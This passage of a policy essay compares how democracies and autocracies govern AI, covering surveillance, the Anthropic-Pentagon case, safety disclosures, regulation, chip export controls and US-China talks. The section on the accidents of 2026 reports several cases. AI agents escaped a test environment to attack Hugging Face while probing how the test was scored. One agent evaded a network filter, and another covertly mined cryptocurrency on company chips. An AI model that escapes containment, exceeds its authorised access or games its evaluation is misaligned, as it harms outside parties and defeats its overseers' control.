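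The courts also disagreed about the facts. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would enforce its terms through training, which might make a defence system "fail to engage". He found that the department had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Lin had found that the terms were only a contractual limit and that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had installed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat.

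On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling against the wider punishment still stands.

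The government's supporters also have a democratic argument. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can't remove Amodei, and few people would want every weapons manufacturer to choose which wars its products could be used in. But the argument is weaker for mass surveillance of Americans, which could make it harder for voters to hold those officials accountable.

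### Which restraints have worked

Courts have helped individuals most, though slowly. Williams waited more than four years for a settlement. Courts are less dependable during a war, when judges are reluctant to tell an army how to operate. Neither court in the Anthropic case had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

Journalists often made the other restraints possible. After Edward Snowden leaked details of the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records to journalists in 2013, an appeals court ruled the programme illegal and Congress ended it in 2015. But Congress also passed the broad 2018 law that the D.C. Circuit applied to Anthropic. Henderson thinks Congress meant that law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. If so, Congress could correct the court by passing a narrower law.

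A company's refusal achieves little if a competitor will do the work. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and other companies took over. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. In 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The unit had reportedly already moved the data.

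China also has some restraints, mostly on companies. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete a law professor's facial data, and since June 2025 national rules have limited how businesses use facial recognition. Suing the police over political surveillance is harder. Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and no major Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused or challenged the requirement in court. Protesters helped end the zero-COVID policy in 2022, but local police have tended to respond to protest by buying more surveillance equipment.

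Citizens of a democracy have legal recourse against these abuses that citizens of an autocracy lack. Williams could sue the police and get their rules changed, while the 15,683 people whom officials sent to camps in one week had no court to turn to. The difference for foreigners is at most one of degree. A Palestinian whom Lavender wrongly marked had no more chance to appeal than a Uyghur whom the Xinjiang platform flagged, although the Palestinian was in a war zone and the Uyghur was living under his own government.

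Russia provides some evidence that this is about regime type and not just China. In 2019 Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested alone and peacefully on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023, but by then Russia had stopped recognising its judgments. Two autocracies are still a small sample, and both are large states with powerful security services.

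Secrecy limits the evidence on each country. China publishes many local procurement contracts, which made *AI-tocracy* possible, but the study's main analysis leaves out provincial contracts, which include almost 40% of the security agencies' AI contracts in Xinjiang. Lawsuits and the press reveal more in the United States, so its abuses are easier to find than those of a more secretive country. Some American work is still hidden. In November 2026 a federal judge called Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology, "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She ordered officials to preserve its records. The government did not acknowledge its bulk collection of phone records until 2013, 12 years after it began. With the same delay, Americans would learn in 2037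 about a surveillance programme that began in 2025.

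## Safety rules and practices in the leading countries

Some of the most alarming AI accidents of 2026 happened inside companies while they were still training or testing their models. A country's caution with advanced AI therefore depends first on its developers, and then on what its government requires of them.

### What developers publish

Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety results, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a newer and much larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to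 only 31 of the models, and only nine had results by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Developers often release one model in many sizes, so a company that tested its best model thoroughly but didn't test 19 small variants would score 5%. The count also starts in 2021, before developers anywhere routinely published such tests. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. Without an American figure counted the same way, we can't tell how large the gap is.

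For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in July. American companies received the three highest grades, with a C+ for Anthropic and a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that three companies failed overall, namely xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). The other two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Z.ai, ranked above xAI.

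The grades partly measure how much the companies disclose. The panel used public information and a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute also campaigns against superintelligence, and its panel thought all nine companies were failing to deal with existential threats.

American companies have a clearer lead in frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many had pledged to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the pledge. By October 2025 no Chinese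 signatory had fulfilled it, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though companies elsewhere had also complied unevenly. The main Chinese exception was the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published a framework and test results with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a similar gap among AI agents. Half of the 30 agents it covered had a safety framework, but only one of the five Chinese agents did. Chinese models trail American ones by months, so the lag doesn't fully explain why most Chinese companies still had no framework two years after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

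The American frameworks are getting weaker, however. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic used to promise to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits Anthropic's argument that close races make developers less careful, but its closest competitors are American.

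Chinese companies are doing more on safety, but from a much lower starting point. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and limits on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites a Concordia database in which Chinese safety papers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50–60 a month by mid-2026. More papers don't necessarily make products safer. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

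### Open-weight release as policy

Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download at least some of their models. Users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot take it back, whereas the developer of a closed model can cut off a user who abuses it.

In July 2026 CAISI judged Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model that was about six months older, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. If the gap is similar for dangerous capabilities, an American company that withholds a model from criminals delays them by about six months, until they can download an equivalent.

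Releasing models openly gives Beijing influence abroad. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* points out that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, and Singapore's flagship model Sea-Lion are both built on Chinese models. DT Next's *Risk and reward*, an opinion column, says China treats AI like nuclear energy, a fairly safe technology to share with friends, while Americans treat it like a nuclear weapon. The column sees Moonshot's plan to release Kimi K3 openly, even though it was close to the best American models, as a sign that Beijing really isn't very worried.

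Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided whether to do so. In a speech that July, Xi encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

On October 16 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering such exports immediately, before the rules were final. Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export the core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. The Commerce Ministry said one of its aims was to keep AI under human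 control.

Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would also ban the export of systems that are very good at hacking, escaping containment or copying themselves, unless they are already public. The ban might keep such systems from foreign criminals, but a Chinese company could still build one, run it in China and lose control of it.

Releasing models openly is weak evidence about the effect of regime type, because it is a common strategy for companies that are behind. Mistral does it in France, and Meta has done it in the United States. A better test would be whether Chinese companies kept releasing their best models once they led, when they would have more to lose commercially.

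### What the law requires

China has the most rules that developers notice day to day, but the European Union and California have gone further on catastrophic risks.

| Jurisdiction | What developers must do | Binding duties on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| China | Register public services, test them mainly for forbidden content, label AI output | None specific to it; guidance only |
| United States (federal) | Nothing specific to frontier models | None; the White House accord is voluntary |
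| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year could owe $1.2 billion in Europe for an offence that would cost it $1 million in California.

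In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out how to approve them. Approval has since become more like registration, though companies must still run a set of tests, mostly on political and social content. Sheehan thinks officials could add tests for hacking ability fairly smoothly, because the inspectors and procedures already exist.

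China has increased enforcement of its AI rules, mainly those on labelling AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The internet regulator penalised ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its AI generator Jimeng, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026). Rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors, but regulators dropped requirements that industry would have struggled to meet, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

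None of this addresses loss of control. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but gave developers no new duties (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*). *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, made loss of control a medium-to-low priority. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes mainly represented the country abroad and did not seem designed to test frontier models.

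Officials have paid more attention to the danger since then. In September 2026 Chinese authorities extended their AI safety guidance to agents and open-source models. In November they were preparing standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly in case it escapes human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) mentions no timetable, so it's too early to tell whether the standards will be binding.

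In the United States, President Trump has rejected guardrails for AI, writing that the only one it needs is a strong and smart president. On September 29, he and six technology companies signed an accord under which each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. California's AI safety law has applied since January 2026, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

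Trump's government has nevertheless delayed a release itself. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter ordering it to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released days earlier. Fable came back about three weeks later with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The department acted faster than any legislature could have, but it published no rule that other companies could follow or critics could examine. A Chinese regulator might have acted in much the same way.

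The EU is democratic and has a binding law on AI. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, still came last in the safety index. Mistral replied that the index doesn't suit its open approach. A company can also comply with the law and get a bad grade because it publishes little.

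Europe and the United States regulate AI so differently that we can infer very little about a country's AI law from the fact that it is a democracy. The EU's AI Act also covers American and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU, so Europeans get some protection from developers in countries where they can't vote. Most people live in countries whose markets are too small for their governments to insist that foreign developers follow local rules.

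### The accidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that someone had broken into its systems over the previous weekend. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents. It had been testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

On August 26, OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to find out how the test was scored. By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests since April.

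OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. It started releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. On September 20, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused more of its work on its most capable models and shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. By the end of September, a Senate committee chairman and the Federal Trade Commission were both investigating AI companies.

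The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within days, as it did with Three Mile Island. This was possible because Hugging Face, the victim, was a separate company from the developer and free to publish what it knew. Disclosure was slower when the developer knew more than anyone else. Anthropic, for example, announced some of its breaches about three months after they happened.

It is harder to judge how well the companies corrected problems. OpenAI lost control of another agent just over three weeks after it restarted its largest run, so it had not fixed the general problem. But it did give up a planned release, at some commercial cost. The companies also decided for themselves when to pause and resume. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.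 The agreement would have given each company's models at least one outside examiner with a motive to find faults.

### Has anything similar happened in China?

In one known case on a smaller scale, researchers connected with Alibaba described an agent that, during training, opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. The company's security systems flagged the activity, and staff at first took it for an ordinary breach. The researchers disclosed this voluntarily in a technical report at the end of 2025, so Chinese developers don't hide every failure, although this one harmed only the company and disclosing it embarrassed nobody in government.

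No comparable attack by Chinese AI agents on another organisation has become public. This is less reassuring if we would be unlikely to hear of one. Suppose that each country has a 50% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that companies would disclose it 90% of the time in the United States but only 20% of the time in China. After a year without any disclosure, the chance that an accident had happened would be 9% in the United States and 44% in China. If China's initial chance were only 20%, because its companies have fewer chips and run fewer agents, the 44% would fall to about 17%.

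These disclosure rates are guesses, but there are reasons to expect less openness in China. According to the summary of Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about a major AI security incident. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, so the government may know of accidents that the public doesn't. California's incident reports are confidential too, though journalists and employees there are freer to reveal what the reports leave out.

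Accidents that cross borders, such as Chernobyl and SARS, are hard to hide. No foreign victim has reported harm from Chinese AI agents, which is some evidence that they have not done anything similar abroad. It provides hardly any evidence about accidents within China.

### Is China readier to slow down?

China has slowed AI several times for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. The delays of 2023 protected censorship, and other decisions protected workers. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data until his employer replaced him with AI. The arbitrators held that adopting AI was the company's own choice, not the kind of unforeseeable change that would justify dismissing him. Chinese courts have also limited such dismissals. These rulings make it more expensive to replace people with AI, but they do not slow the development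 of more capable models.

China has also been unwilling to slow down together with the United States. When Amodei called on companies to slow frontier AI development in September 2026, both governments refused. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. China's reluctance is understandable, since a joint slowdown would preserve the American lead.

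China might behave differently if it were ahead. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese policy since 2017 has gone through cycles, with leaders favouring growth when they feel technologically weak and tightening control when they feel strong. After ChatGPT appeared, for example, they gave companies more freedom so that China could catch up. If the pattern continued, a Chinese lead would bring more regulation, whereas Trump has used the American lead as a reason not to slow down. But the record covers less than a decade, and the control that Singer and Sheehan describe is largely ideological. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly warns that the party's political goals are central to its idea of safety.

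The best-documented pauses over dangerous behaviour by AI systems so far were voluntary decisions by private American companies. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have stopped a major training run for that reason. Chinese companies may not yet have had as much cause to, and one that did stop might not disclose it. A Chinese legal scholar whose work Concordia describes wants the state to have explicit power to pause AI. Shih's account suggests that the party could probably stop a company without such a law. But a law could specify in advance which test results should lead to a pause, so that the decision would not depend on an official's willingness to bring Xi bad news.

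## Choosing partners and leaders by country

Governments and AI companies already treat some countries differently from others in at least five kinds of decision.

| Decision | Who makes it | How country matters now |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips | US Commerce Department | Sales to China, the Gulf states and many other places need a licence |
| Hosting large data centres | Commerce Department and the companies that build them | Host governments negotiate terms with Washington |
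| Investing in AI companies | The companies, with US review of some foreign stakes | Each company decides whose money to accept |
| Using the strongest models | AI companies, sometimes the Commerce Department | Several American companies refuse customers in China |
| Joining safety work | Governments and research institutes | The network of AI safety institutes formed in 2024 left China out |

### Why country is a tempting test

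A company has to obey whichever government can jail its staff. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, so a Chinese customer may be unable to keep a promise to protect an American model's secrets, even if the promise was sincere.

Regime type is also easy to look up and usually changes slowly, while a company can change owners quickly or hide who they are. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* relays a *New York Times* investigation of New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department had cleared to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Reporters found its listed address near Beijing empty, and corporate records linked its owners to an investment firm that the US government had restricted. An official who refused every buyer in China would not have had to check the company's address or ownership.

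Soon after the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that democracies should pool their resources because the United States and its allies accounted for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development. In CSET's survey of officials from more than a dozen allies and partners, 80% said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI, though they might answer differently today.

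But jurisdiction is also a problem with democracies. In 2026 the US government threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, and ordered it to cut foreigners off from its newest models. A German hospital that relied on one of those models would have lost it for about three weeks, although Germany is a democracy and an ally. American democracy still helped, because Anthropic could challenge the government's other measures in court.

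Country is also a crude guide to how a partner will behave. The *AI Safety Index* gave failing grades to an American, a French and a Chinese company, so a rule admitting developers from democracies would have let in two of the three. Governments change too, and America's steep decline on V-Dem's index took only two years, about as long as it can take to plan and build a large data centre.

Rules about countries can easily lead to suspicion of people from those countries. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" against economic espionage. The department charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer and American citizen born in China, with hiding his links to Chinese institutions, then dropped the case a year later. Such suspicion can also drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's statements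 about China, including its use of the phrase "adversarial nation", accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave.

### The H200 and the chip controls

The United States restricted sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. It has changed direction several times since President Trump returned to office.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington blocks the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules |
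| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts reviewing H200 applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries |

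China was a closed autocracy throughout, so its regime type can't explain any of these reversals. They had more to do with trade talks and lobbying.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the January rule's conditions. Nvidia could ship to China at most half as many of the chips as it shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, buyers had to screen their own customers, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the country.

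China then bought far fewer H200 chips than Washington allowed. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the two companies had to keep most of their allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland.

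Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 it announced it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, but a CSET researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had already been refusing most deliveries.

Both sides of the American debate expected H200 sales to matter more than they did. Opponents feared that the chips would let China catch up, and Nvidia argued that selling them would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to have restricted imports because it also expected them to create dependence, even though its companies were short of computing power. This weakens the objection that export controls push China to build its own chip industry, since Beijing is promoting that industry even when the US allows sales.

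The November rule deals with the loophole that the House of Representatives had voted to close in January. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a restricted company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Because the test is jurisdiction rather than people's nationality, the rule covers Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore but not an independent start-up that Chinese citizens founded there.

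The embargo list does not divide countries by regime type. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Iraq and Lebanon, which hold contested elections, among the embargoed countries, but not Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, whose citizens cannot vote for their rulers.

The same rule requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, officials will consider how well each country enforces export controls and whether it cooperates with American investigators. These criteria concern a country's conduct, and the rule covers Brazil even though it is a democracy. A country can also improve its conduct more quickly than it can change its regime.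 Malaysia's trade minister had said the week before that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule also formally repealed a Biden-era plan that sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 partners, all democracies. But Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle tier with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Poland and Portugal are members of NATO, so neither regime type nor alliance explains which countries were in the top tier.

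### The Gulf agreements

In May 2025 Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a group of data centres that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI and several partners are responsible for the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE. Reuters reported at the time that a draft agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centres there. The same week, Nvidia and AMD announced deals with Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state.

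The Commerce Department later approved exports, but of far fewer chips. In November 2025 it let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The Emirates and China are both closed autocracies, so a policy based on regime type would treat them much the same. But the Emirates host American troops and have money to invest in the United States. Alliance also mattered more than regime type in Pax Silica, a group that Washington launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. Qatar and the Emirates joined within weeks.

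American conditions changed how the Emirati AI company G42 behaved. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, G42 sold its holdings in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Refusing to deal with autocracies at all would have given it no reason to do either. But the conditions mainly protect chips and models from China, and do much less to stop the Emirati government from using AI against its residents, most of whom are foreigners with no political rights.

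### Customers and investors

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in places it does not serve, such as China. It argued from jurisdiction, saying that an authoritarian government could force such companies to hand over data or help its intelligence services. Anthropic described the danger as coming from authoritarian regions, but in practice its test is a list of countries, and it sells Claude in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

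By contrast, Anthropic loosened its policy on investors. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for national security reasons, though an Emirati state fund bought part of the stake. In July 2025, *WIRED* published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but said it was hard to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round in September.

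Amodei argued in his defence that money is different from hardware. He still opposed large data centres in the Gulf because a government can seize a data centre, while a shareholder with no vote and no access to the models controls very little. The distinction is reasonable, and it judges a partner by what it could do rather than by its regime. But he acknowledged that a company hoping for more money next year may hesitate to offend potential investors.

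### One data centre under three rules

Suppose an American company wants to build a 1-gigawatt data centre in an autocracy that is a close American ally. The data centre would hold about 500,000 advanced chips if each used about 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

A company that chose partners by regime type would not place its chips in an autocracy, because the host would have no independent courts to protect the company's property and no voters to object if the government used the chips for repression.

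Judged by alliance, the answer is yes. The host depends on American protection, and if the United States refuses, it might buy from Huawei.

A rule based on verifiable conduct requires more work, because the answer depends on three sets of safeguards:

- **Inspection.** American staff could count the chips and check who is using them. But under the November threshold, a Chinese company would need only 750 H200s' worth of computing power, at most 0.15% of the campus, so inspectors would have to check even small customers and who owns them.
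- **Control of model weights.** Anyone who copies the weights (the trained parameters) has the model. The company could encrypt them and keep the keys in the United States. Security researchers have broken this kind of protection when they had physical access to the hardware, though, and the host would have that.
- **Protection from seizure.** A treaty could forbid the host from taking the site, but soldiers could still take it. If the chance of a seizure were 2% a year, it would be almost 10% over five years, roughly the useful life of the chips.

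The company should therefore plan for what the host would gain by seizing the site. If the host got only hardware, it would have many chips that lost value each year and could not easily get spare parts for them. If it also got the weights of a leading model, it would immediately catch up with the United States. So it might be sensible to run older models for paying customers at the site, but not to train or store the newest ones there.

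The rules disagree about other sites too.

| Proposed site | Regime type | Alliance | Verifiable conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied autocracy that accepts all the safeguards | No | Yes | Yes, for limited uses |
| Allied autocracy that refuses inspection | No | Yes | No |
| Neutral democracy that accepts all the safeguards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Allied democracy that refuses inspection | Yes | Yes | No |

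Conduct is the best of the three tests where inspectors can check it, because it concerns what people fear. But inspection shows only what a host country is doing now. Regime type is some evidence of what it might do later, if a new ruler or a crisis gives it a reason to break its commitments and nobody in the country can stop it. None of the three tests covers every danger. For example, a site in the Gulf would be within range of Iranian missiles however its owners behaved.

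### What the Cold War shows about agreements

Reducing some AI risks requires cooperation with rivals as well as partners. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations during the Cold War.

In arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, verification mattered more than trust. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water needed no inspectors, because instruments could detect most such tests from far away. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let the United States station inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. A closed state can therefore accept intrusive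 inspection, though Mikhail Gorbachev was already opening up the Soviet Union when he agreed to it.

Democracies are not always reliable partners either, since a new government may reject what the last one signed. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

Limits on AI look harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Nobody outside a data centre can tell whether its chips are training a dangerous model or serving millions of customers, so an agreement to limit training would need inspectors or special chips inside the data centres of both countries.

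### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments described the talks in nearly the same way but gave them different names. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

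The United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, held talks in Geneva in 2024, and agreed later that year that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the most important American one was an executive order by President Biden that President Trump has since revoked. Similar wording also doesn't show that the two governments would accept the same limits.

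Before his trip to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Washington issued its new chip rule three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China still promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the presidents agreed on minimum guardrails. That claim is best treated as unconfirmed, especially since EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says Trump spoke against global rules that might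 constrain AI. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel could be useful even if the talks achieve nothing else. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a US government attack unless Washington warned it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. China is ahead on the first step, because its network operators must already report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. The United States has no national reporting rule for frontier AI, so a company could tell California about an accident without telling the White House.

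A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If Chinese officials need permission from top leaders before they can admit a mistake, they will be slowest to answer during the most serious incidents.

### Does a large American lead make agreement likelier?

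Anthropic says that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, offers some support for this view. He thinks cooperation is complicated because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

During the Cold War, there was no consistent relationship between the size of the American nuclear lead and the chance of an agreement. In 1946, when the United States had a monopoly, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. In 1963, when the two countries agreed to the test ban, the United States had more than six times as many warheads. In 1972, when they first limited their long-range missiles, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

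An American lead worsens China's prospects without an agreement, so China should be willing to accept less, but it also gives the United States less reason to offer anything. The effect depends on how the agreement would change the gap. If the United States were 18 months ahead and China expected to halve the gap over the next two years, a two-year freeze on training larger models would leave China nine months further behind than it expected. China would probably refuse unless it got something in return, such as chips. If China thought it had no hope of catching up, the same freeze would leave it no worse off. An incident channel does not change the gap, and the two governments agreed to set one up when most estimates of the American lead were well under a year.

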